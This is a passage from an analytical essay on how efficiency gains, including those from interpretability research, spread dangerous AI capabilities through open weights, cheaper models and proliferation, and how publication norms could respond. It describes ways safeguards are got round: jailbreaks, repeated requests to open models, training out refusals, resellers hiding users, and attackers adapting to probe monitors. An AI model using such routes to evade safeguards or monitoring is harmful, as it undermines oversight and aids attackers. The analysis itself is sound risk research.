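Only the threefold rate comes from measurements, and it leaves out cheaper chips, so the full cost probably falls faster. The twentyfold rate is a forecast, and across its 80% interval a twofold saving could be worth anywhere from less than two months to twelve months. All three rates concern training. The price of running a given capability may fall at a quite different rate, so the table shouldn't be applied directly to savings from a smaller KV cache.

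The gains from the findings so far are modest. Hyena matched a transformer with 20% less training computation, so k is 1.25, which is worth about two months if D is 6. The 90-fold saving from Prasad and colleagues' probes applies only to scoring. If scoring made up half the cost of a training run, the probes would cut the total cost by a factor of 1.98, a gain of just under six months. Making the probes free would add little, because the other half of the cost would remain.

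The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Costs keep falling at the same rate. If progress slows down, D gets longer and every saving is worth more time.
- The saving combines fully with later ones. DuoAttention would save less on a model whose designers had already limited half the layers to a short window.
- Nobody else would have found the same thing. If another team would have found it three months later, the finding gains at most three months, and nothing for people who could only have afforded the capability after that. Evan Miller proposed his change to softmax in the same year as StreamingLLM, so some of these windows may have been short.

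The trend of falling costs may already include savings from interpretability, since it reflects improvements from every source. Adding a typical interpretability saving on top of the trend would then count that saving twice. It makes more sense to ask how much more slowly costs would have fallen without interpretability research.

Suppose costs halve every six months and interpretability supplies a tenth of that progress, measured in halvings. Over three years, costs halve six times, falling by a factor of 64. Without interpretability, the same fall would take 40 months instead of 36. This four-month gain keeps growing for as long as the field keeps contributing, whereas a single finding gives a fixed gain.

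A tenth may be far too high. In a related discussion, one participant guessed that if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety without worrying about spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. At 1%, the gain after three years would be about eleven days. But most of the work on caches and compression came from engineers trying to cut costs, so the share would be higher under a broad definition of interpretability, though nobody has measured it.

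The same formula gives a smaller gain at the peak, because a leading developer's budget grows while costs fall. A buyer with a fixed budget benefits only from the falling costs. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year. If its training budget grew at that rate and efficiency also improved fourfold a year, its effective computing power would grow sixteenfold a year, or double every three months. A twofold saving would then bring its next model forward by three months, but would bring an existing capability within the fixed-budget buyer's reach six months sooner. So even if the finding works equally well at both scales, "it would have happened soon anyway" is a better answer to the worry about the peak than to the worry about price.

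The bitter lesson reply also works better for small savings than for very large ones. If training costs halve every six months anyway, and the deep understanding that Bushnaq hopes for made training a thousand times cheaper, the gain would equal about five years of ordinary progress.

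## How cheaper capability reaches more actors

Someone who can afford a capability six months sooner still needs access to a model that has it. They can pay a company that runs one, download one and run it themselves, or train their own. Each route depends on different savings, and only the first always involves a company that can see how people use the model.

When a capability gets cheaper, the number of groups that gain access to it depends on how money is distributed among them. Suppose the number of groups that can spend at least B dollars is proportional to B^(−a). Making a capability k times cheaper then multiplies the number of groups that can afford it by k^a. With a = 1, ten times as many groups can spend $1 million as can spend $10 million, and halving the price doubles the number of groups that can afford the capability. With a = 0.5, halving the price adds about 41%. Most of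 the new groups won't want to hurt anyone, and some of those that do will lack the skill. But a lower price also helps attackers who could already pay, because at half the price the same budget covers twice as many targets.

### Buying, downloading and training

Customers of a closed model send their prompts to the company's computers. If the company passes on a saving, such as one from a smaller KV cache, every customer gets the lower price at once. The company can still read the prompts, refuse some of them and close accounts.

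OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made eight would have a slightly better than even chance that the model would comply at least once. But OpenAI can notice repeated attempts, and it applies stricter limits and closer monitoring to accounts it considers risky. The weakness in these measures is that the company may not know who the customer is. The copying campaigns that Anthropic described relied on fraudulent accounts, and resellers add another layer between the company and the user.

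Nobody can notice when the user of a downloaded model keeps repeating a request it has refused. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused its hacking tasks but complied after being asked again a few times. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also notes that users can often train refusals out of a model once they have its weights. Even without such training, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai), refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

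The developer of an open-weight model can decide whether and when to release the weights, but can't take them back afterward. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of the next version, GLM-5.3, to finish safety work.

The best open-weight models need expensive hardware. Even at 4 bits each, Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights alone fill twenty 80 GB chips, so most people who want to use the model will pay somebody else to run it. In October, Moonshot AI charged $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). A provider could refuse these customers, but Moonshot released the weights in November, so a customer who gets refused can look for a more permissive host or rent the chips directly.

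Quantization and layer removal matter most for people who want to run models on their own machines. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models from a year or less earlier. So a capability may reach people with a rack of rented chips within months, and people with a gaming computer somewhat later.

Training an equivalent model takes the most money and skill of any route. The savings that help here are more efficient training, distillation and cheaper rollouts. Few groups can train an equivalent of a leading model even after large savings, but if one does and publishes the weights, everyone else can download them.

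| Saving | Closed provider | Downloaded model | Own training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller KV cache | Lower prices, if the company passes the saving on | More conversations per chip | Cheaper rollouts |
| Quantization, layer removal | Lower prices, but only the company can do it | Fewer or cheaper chips | Cheaper rollouts |
| Distillation | Cheaper small versions of the company's own models | Better small models to download | Less spending on reinforcement learning |
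| More efficient training | Little direct effect on the price of an existing model | More developers able to publish a strong model | Lower cost of an equivalent |

### The leader's head start

Pilz and colleagues work out what falling training costs mean for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons. In one of their examples, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, halving about every six months.

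As in the example with two budgets, the developers with the most computing power usually reach a dangerous capability first, and smaller companies and eventually individuals follow as costs fall. Heim and Pilz point out in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that the capability spreads this way even if the leading developer restricts access to its own model.

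Pilz and colleagues call the time between the first discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors the critical period. They want governments and leading developers to use it to prepare:

- Leading developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and share what they find with governments. Without thorough testing, the critical period could start before anyone knows about it.
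- They could use their stronger models for defence, for example to find and fix security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Even if their models are no better than an attacker's, they can run many more copies.
- Governments could restrict other things an attacker needs. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would make it harder to build a pathogen even if models made the knowledge widely available.

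Some capabilities may favour the attacker so strongly that even a better model can't provide a defence. A very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a slightly worse one. Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to limit the spread of such capabilities. They also note that leading developers may not always reach dangerous capabilities first, because specialised biology models can be dangerous without much computing power. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth as much computing power as GPT-3.

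The critical period could be long if everyone had to train their own models. Suppose costs halve every six months and budgets stay fixed. A group with a hundredth of the leader's budget has to wait between six and seven halvings, or about 40 months, and a group with a millionth of the budget waits about ten years. A new saving that everyone shares would shorten the wait for a capability the leader already has. It wouldn't shorten the gap for capabilities that nobody has reached yet, because the leader and the follower would both reach them sooner by the same amount.

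Pilz and colleagues later drop these simplifications. Leaders increase their budgets faster than others and keep their best methods secret, both of which lengthen the critical period. Stealing a model's weights shortens it, and so does publishing them, which spreads the capability immediately and permanently. In late 2026, the critical period for most groups therefore depends much less on what they could train than on when a company such as Moonshot AI or Zhipu publishes a good enough model.

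### Do cheap models catch up?

Gundlach and colleagues base their "Meek Models" argument, that models trained on a small, fixed budget will approach the best, on an empirical formula for a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token (the logarithm of perplexity):

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, adjusted for better methods. The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of computing removes. Above the floor, each tenfold increase in C cuts the remaining loss by about 30%, so the absolute gains get smaller and smaller.

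A leader and a follower both start with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ operations. Every year, cheaper chips multiply what a dollar buys by 1.4, and better methods multiply it by 2.8. Both developers benefit from this, so the follower's effective computing power grows 3.9-fold a year without any extra spending. The leader also spends about 3.6 times more each year, which makes its growth 14-fold. The formula then gives these results:

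| Years | Leader's spending | Follower's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $338 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $114 trillion | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

The gap is widest after a little over three years, then shrinks. The $114 trillion in the last row is about what the world economy produces in a year, so no leader could keep up this growth. But a leader that spends less ends up closer to the follower, so the gap would still shrink. The timing is much less certain. Using an older estimate of how loss falls with computing power, Gundlach and colleagues find that the gap would keep growing for about ten years.

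People who only use a model may catch up faster than people who train one. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year. They also note that a tenfold fall lets a user on a fixed budget run a model ten times larger, which would normally take 100 times as much computing power to train. But such users depend on someone else to train the larger model and offer it for sale or download, and their progress soon stops at the best model available.

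Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether cheaper models are catching up with the best ones. Among models that cost between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens, the best had rapidly approached the best models at any price. But when they compared models by size, as a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap seemed constant or growing.

The argument also assumes that every model learns from the same fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach a model things that aren't in that text. This is a serious limitation when applying the argument to hacking, where much of the recent progress has come from later stages of training. They also doubt that the argument holds in contests, where a small difference in skill can decide who wins.

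Fogelson and colleagues' 2026 follow-up showed that convergence depends on how one measures performance, and it applies the same distinction to dangerous capabilities. Some harms come from a model crossing a threshold. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through a key step in making a weapon, a better model may not add much. If costs keep falling, developers with fixed budgets will eventually cross the same threshold. For other harms, extra performance may never stop mattering. An attacker with a stronger model can hit more targets, move faster and adapt to the network's defenders, so the richest attackers could keep an advantage indefinitely.

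### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the gap grew by a day each day after that. The figure therefore depends partly on how recently a strong open model was released. It also leaves out models that companies use internally, so open-weight models are probably further behind the true peak.

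Using its own index, Epoch AI found a similar average gap of four months for January to May 2026. Other tests show longer gaps. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compares models on 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions or tuned their models to them, in which case the private tests are the better guide.

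In cybersecurity, Epoch AI reported in October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI had tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, in the summer. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a small company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind closed ones. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so their results don't show whether the gap has changed since the summer.

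When closed models improve quickly, open-weight models that trail them by even several months can be much less capable. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, so these prices aren't for the same result. On short tasks that both models always solved, which make for a fairer comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. On a similar set, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. An attacker who needs only the easier tasks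 can therefore get the old capability at a much lower price.

### Cheap models in cyberattacks

The newest closed models are much more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the institute's hardest simulated company network, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

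An ordinary criminal couldn't get this result for $168, because AISI tested the models with OpenAI's safeguards turned off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. But the safeguards exist only because OpenAI runs the model. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind closed ones, people will be able to download a model of similar ability by about the middle of 2027. This estimate is loose, since AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models have made since April.

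Attackers already use the cheaper models. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says the NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The software came from security testers, who use it to attack networks with the owner's permission.

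So the attackers are downloading open models, or using closed ones through resellers who hide the attackers' identities from the provider. The NCSC doesn't describe anyone training their own model for attacks. It also doesn't say how many attacks used open models and how many used resold access, which would help to show how well companies with closed models control who uses them.

These attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attackers worked faster, more persistently and at lower cost, but they used familiar methods. This is close to a pure access effect, though the NCSC counts attacks rather than attackers, so it isn't clear whether more people are attacking or the same people are attacking more often.

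Defenders have been using at least part of their head start. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, said in early November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Attackers can also learn from a published fix where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. For flaws like these, defenders have only the days or weeks between when a fix is published and when it reaches people's computers, even if open models stay half a year behind.

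None of this evidence links the spread of capability to interpretability. Scores and release dates show when an open model caught up, but not what made that possible. The NCSC names hacking software, open models and resold access. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the model's developer, Zhipu, as saying that it has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows the first stage. Kimi K3.1 Pro does contain the linear attention layers that Moonshot tested on a task descended from research on induction heads, but there is no estimate of how much later the model would have appeared, or how much more it would have cost, without that research.

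## Whether wider access is a separate risk

If wider access were only a side effect of progress at the frontier, the danger would stop growing once every leading developer stopped improving its best model, even if existing capability kept getting cheaper.

### Harm without a stronger model

Wider access can raise risk even if peak capability stays the same. Suppose 1,000 groups can afford a dangerous capability, one in 1,000 wants to do serious harm with it, and such a group has a 5% chance of succeeding each year. We should then expect one successful attack every twenty years. If the price falls a hundredfold, and the number of groups that can afford the capability is inversely proportional to its price, 100,000 groups will have it and we should expect five successful attacks a year. The newcomers are probably less skilled, but even if they succeed only a tenth as often, we should expect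 about one successful attack every two years.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any serious weapon. But people with such intentions exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent heavily on biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed with anthrax partly because it grew a vaccine strain that couldn't make people ill. The cult had money but lacked expert advice, which a cheap and capable model might supply.

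A dangerous model is also harder to contain when more developers can build it. Suppose that three companies can build one, and each has a 2% chance per year of publishing the weights or having them stolen. The chance that this happens to at least one of them in a given year is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. With 30 companies it is 45%, and with 100 it is 87%. This assumes that all the companies are equally careful, though a small firm in a hurry will often be less careful than a large one. An agreement not to release such a model is also more likely to fail with more companies, because a single release by any of them defeats it.

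Nobody can reverse a leak. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its first Llama model, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. Stolen software can also do damage long after its owner knows about the theft. In 2017, hackers published an exploit for Windows that they had taken from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had already issued a fix, but many computers didn't have it, so attacks using the exploit still caused billions of dollars of damage.

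### Rules built for a few developers

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) argues that most plans for governing AI assume that a dangerous model needs enormous computing power. If so, only a few companies can build one, their data centres are hard to hide, and regulators can use the amount of computation as a rough measure of danger. Kembery describes five developments that weaken this assumption. These are small models, models hidden from regulators, augmented models (existing ones made more capable without retraining from scratch), decentralised computing and open weights. As these spread, governments see less of what is being developed and have more people in more countries to regulate, and they can't undo a release.

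As training becomes more efficient, a rule based on computation can stop covering the capabilities it was meant to cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though officials can also designate smaller ones. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations will take fewer than 10²⁵ about two years later. A finding that makes training twice as efficient brings that date forward by 7.6 months. Officials can lower the threshold, but then they have to supervise many more developers, most of them harmless.

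Older models also pose a continuing risk that rules about new models don't address. Kembery uses the term "capability keys" for information that gets more out of a model without much extra computation, such as a prompting method or a set of training examples. Kembery cites an estimate that some of these techniques gave gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training computation, for less than 1% of the cost. The steering vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained would fit the definition, although that experiment covered only mathematics.

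Open weights have mattered much more than decentralised computing, which was tiny in 2024. Kembery gives the example of Akash, a marketplace that offered 85 of the A100 chips then common in AI, when a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400. Only a few companies publish the strongest open weights, so a government with influence over Moonshot AI, Zhipu and similar companies could still slow the spread of capability a great deal, whereas overseeing Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would not have that effect.

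Wider access is a separate risk from higher peak capability because it can grow while the peak stays the same, and limits on the strongest models don't stop it. The two risks are still connected. Somebody has to reach a capability before it can get cheap, so slower progress at the frontier would eventually mean fewer capabilities to spread.

### Would the capability spread anyway?

One objection is that interpretability has little to do with wider access. Capability spreads through better chips, distillation and published weights, and all three would continue if interpretability research stopped.

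The objection is especially strong for people who can't train their own model and are waiting for somebody to publish one. A training method based on interpretability helps them only if it brings the release forward, and a method for shrinking models helps them only if it lets a published model run on hardware they can get. In 2022, LLM.int8() let owners of gaming cards run larger published models. Since then, general methods such as random rotations have taken over much of the work of shrinking models.

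Withholding a finding may also achieve little, because other people can discover it independently. In 1973 a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ worked out the encryption method now called RSA, and the agency kept it secret. Three researchers at MIT found it independently in 1977 and published it. GCHQ had the method to itself for only four years, in a field with very few researchers outside government. An efficiency trick for language models would probably stay secret for much less time, since thousands of engineers are looking for one.

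How much this lowers the stakes depends on whether other researchers would have made the same advances anyway. The earlier estimate, of about eleven days over three years for a field that supplies 1% of the progress in reducing cost, assumed they would not. If they would have made them a few weeks later, losing the field would cause an even shorter delay. Either way, interpretability's share looks small on present evidence, though a breakthrough of the sort Lucius Bushnaq hopes for would change that.

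But this argument is different from the bitter lesson reply. It depends on what chipmakers, rival companies and publishers of open weights are doing, and it would be just as strong if Sutton were wrong about scale. It also concerns only how much interpretability adds to the risk from wider access, and that risk could still be very large.

### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Wider access also helps defenders, as it did with cryptography. For decades after the Second World War, strong encryption needed expensive machines, and governments had a near-monopoly on it. By the 1990s an ordinary personal computer could do the calculations, and US export controls couldn't contain software that anyone could copy. Criminals benefited, but so did everyone who has since paid for something online. Encryption mostly protects its user, so on balance wider access made people safer.

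In cybersecurity, the effect of wider access depends heavily on how careful the defender is. Suppose a program has ten flaws. A careful defender has a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one, and an attacker then has a 10% chance of finding each flaw that remains. The chance that the attacker finds at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.1)¹⁰, or about 10%. If searching gets cheaper and both sides search twice, the defender's chance of missing each flaw falls to 1%, and the attacker's chance of finding each remaining flaw rises to 19%. The chance that the attacker finds at least one then falls to about 2%.

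A careless defender, who finds each flaw with a probability of only 10%, gets the opposite result. When both sides double their efforts, the attacker's chance of finding a way in rises from 61% to 81%. The same saving therefore helps a company that searches thoroughly and installs its fixes, but leaves a less careful one more exposed. Defenders will also double their efforts only if they spend the saving on more searching, and many organisations will keep the money instead.

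Defenders seem worse off in biology than in software, because they can't protect people by sending out an update. In the early 2000s researchers made poliovirus from scratch using its published genetic sequence. An attacker can choose when to start and needs to succeed only once. Better models could also help design vaccines, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute them, and cheaper AI speeds up those steps much less than it speeds up design.

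The objection therefore holds for only some capabilities. A saving on a general-purpose model lowers the price of all its capabilities, and whoever discovers it can't limit the saving to defensive uses.

### What people gain from access

Most people who get a cheaper model will use it for ordinary work, and any assessment of the risk has to weigh those benefits against the harm. People can run a small model on a phone or laptop without sending private data to a company's servers. Researchers can inspect an open-weight model and may find faults that its developer missed. Businesses can adapt one to a local language or a narrow task that no large company would build a product for.

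Some people also want wide access as a check on power, because they think a technology this important shouldn't belong to a few companies. They often call this "democratising" AI. Kembery objects to the word because democracy is a way for a group to make decisions, and a democratic country might well decide to restrict a dangerous tool. Kembery adds that wider access gives direct control to fewer people than the word suggests, since most people don't write software. Kembery also points out that the public can benefit from a new drug without running the model that helped find it.

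The objection to the word is fair, but the worry about power remains. Someone who depends on a closed model can lose access whenever the company raises its prices, changes its rules or comes under pressure from a government, while someone with a copy of the weights keeps it. Cheaper capability does much less to make people equal than to make them independent. In the example with two budgets, the shared saving gave the small company a useful model of its own but didn't reduce the large company's lead.

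Wide access could even concentrate power. If anyone with a gaming computer could help start a pandemic, governments would want to watch everyone who owns one. Kembery warns that regulators might face the impossible job of overseeing nearly every device as powerful as a smartphone. People who value access because they distrust central control therefore have their own reason to keep the most dangerous capabilities from spreading that far.

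Kembery prefers a compromise called "structured access", in which people use a model through an interface that doesn't let them copy it or remove its safeguards. This keeps many of the benefits and some of the control, but leaves users dependent on whoever runs the interface. It can't be applied to weights that are already public.

### Cheaper monitoring

Interpretability might reduce the danger of wider access while also lowering the price. A small company that can now afford to offer customers a capable model may not be able to afford a second model to watch for misuse. It could probably afford a probe, though, because a probe reads activations that the first model computes anyway.

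Neel Nanda described one such test in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. His team at Google DeepMind wanted to detect harmful requests, such as help with cybercrime, when the user had added a jailbreak, which is text designed to stop the model refusing. The jailbreaks worked, but the model's activations still represented the request as harmful, and a simple probe detected this 99.9% of the time. The probe also did very well on kinds of jailbreak it had not been trained on, better than a more elaborate method based on sparse autoencoders.

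Nanda warned that people would be too impressed by the 99.9%. Attackers had not yet had much chance to practise against probes, and they will adapt if companies start to rely on them. Probes also raise false alarms. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and the probe wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000. It will flag about 1,000 harmless requests along with the 100 harmful ones, so a more accurate method has to check every flagged request.

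Even so, checking 1,100 requests costs far less than checking a million. Nanda suggested that a large company could cut its monitoring costs about a hundredfold by running an expensive monitor on only the most suspicious 1% of activity. This was a rough calculation, not a measured saving.

Cheap monitoring benefits small companies that host open-weight models, and many customers will use such hosts because the best open models need so many chips. Monitoring doesn't stop an attacker who downloads the weights, because the attacker controls the software and can leave out the probe. So interpretability can make access safer when someone other than the user runs the model and wants to prevent misuse. Downloaded models are the harder problem, and for them interpretability mostly just lowers the cost of use.

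### From a gap in an argument to a reason to act

The bitter lesson reply doesn't address the risk from wider access. This follows from the reply's subject and would be true even if the risk were tiny, so it gives almost no reason to think the risk is large enough to change what interpretability researchers should do. Showing that would require an estimate of the risk's size.

Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to withhold a finding that only lowers costs. Let m be the number of months by which withholding it would delay access, h the expected harm from each month of earlier access, b the benefit from each month, and s the safety benefit that people lose if they never see the finding. Withholding is worthwhile if

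m × (h − b) > s.

If price keeps people out, the earlier formula gives m = D × log₂(k). The value is smaller if other people would soon find the same thing, and close to zero if everyone is waiting for the next open-weight release and the finding doesn't bring that release forward.

A saving like Hyena's brings access forward by about 1.9 months if costs halve every six months. If each month of earlier access does $50 million more harm than good, withholding the finding prevents about $97 million of net harm. But if publishing it would help safety researchers enough to cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in 100,000, that benefit is worth $100 million, which roughly cancels the harm. Nobody can measure a change that small, and if it were actually one in 10,000, the benefit would be about ten times the harm. The harm from access is also hard to estimate, because a very small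 chance of an engineered pandemic could outweigh all the ordinary cybercrime.

Researchers can measure the size of a saving fairly well and can roughly estimate the number of months. They have no good figures for the other quantities. For instance, the NCSC's report of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks doesn't estimate the cost of the damage, and it can't be used to work out how much less damage there would have been if cheap models had arrived a month later. Even the sign of h − b is uncertain. If cheap models do more good than harm, there is no case for withholding a finding that only makes them cheaper.

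The estimate depends on the kind of research. Work on induction heads taught people a lot about how models learn and had at most a small, indirect effect on costs, so withholding it would have lost a lot and gained very little. DuoAttention and SmoothQuant greatly reduced memory use and did little for safety, so in principle they are better candidates for secrecy. But safety researchers could not have withheld these papers, which came from engineers who wanted to cut costs.

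### Rules for publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan proposed "differential publishing". A researcher can show a finding to a few trusted people, post it on a forum where many readers care about safety, put it on a public preprint server, or submit it to a conference, and each step reaches more people who may use it for other ends. They suggested starting with the trusted few if a finding could raise capability a lot, and publishing widely if it couldn't. In their view, probes and further examples of known mechanisms carry little risk, while a basic insight about how networks store information carries more. They recommended caution in doubtful cases because publication can't be undone.

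They counted savings as capability, and one of their examples of a risky breakthrough was an insight that cut the computing that transformers need tenfold. But they weighed a saving in the same way as a stronger model, and the two call for different precautions. Only a company with a huge budget can use a finding to raise the peak, so the most dangerous people to tell are the staff of leading labs, who are also likely to be in a safety researcher's trusted circle. If a finding only makes existing models cheaper to run, telling a few large companies is fairly safe, and telling everybody else is the danger. A finding that makes training cheaper in general can raise the peak and also make existing capability cheaper, so no group is clearly safe to tell unless its members promise not to use it.

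Nanda favors openness because he thinks interpretability is hard, important and not yet good enough. He wants many more people to work on it, including academics who also care about capability, and they can't build on research they never see. Secrecy also keeps researchers from getting the criticism that would expose their mistakes. He thinks the choice of project matters more than the decision to publish, because work that would do harm if published was probably not worth doing. Before publishing, he would ask whether a result directly helps people improve models without helping anyone understand them better.

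That question would flag a pure efficiency trick but not the work on induction heads, which seems right in both cases. But it doesn't distinguish a trick that helps a billion-dollar training run from one that helps a million people with gaming computers. Nanda argues more broadly that indirect effects are too hard to trace to be worth much worry. Estimates of most cost savings from interpretability so far are small and uncertain, which supports his argument.

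*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the 2026 survey, also opposes restrictions on interpretability research. It argues that openness lets outsiders check results and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden, and that the possibility of misuse calls for care in deploying and evaluating the research. The misuse it describes is attacks on safeguards. If someone publishes how a model refuses dangerous requests, an attacker may write a request that avoids triggering the refusal. The survey therefore advises researchers to work with developers to fix a weakness before publishing the details, and to withhold some details where the potential harm warrants it.

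This is sensible advice for a flaw in a safeguard, because once a developer fixes the flaw, the published details lose most of their value to attackers. A fall in price has no equivalent fix. Delaying publication would help only if somebody used the time to prepare, such as by repairing software or screening orders for synthetic DNA. The survey doesn't discuss cheaper capability as a risk of interpretability.

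Soares proposes a closed network whose members share findings with each other and agree not to use them for capability. This would keep both frontier-advancing and cost-reducing findings from the public. But his stated reason concerns only the frontier, so it wouldn't justify withholding a finding that only made last year's models cheaper.

Of these positions, Kembery's comes closest to treating the two kinds of finding differently, because it compares how much a piece of information adds to what malicious people can do with how much everyone else gains. A method that let people run a dangerous model on a desktop computer would do badly on this test, and much worse than one that worked only in the largest data centres, even if the latter raised peak capability. But Kembery doesn't apply the test consistently to efficiency. Kembery says the public should have information about making models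 cheaper, then a few lines later lists powerful pruning techniques among the possible hazards. Both descriptions can be right, depending on what the pruned model can do.
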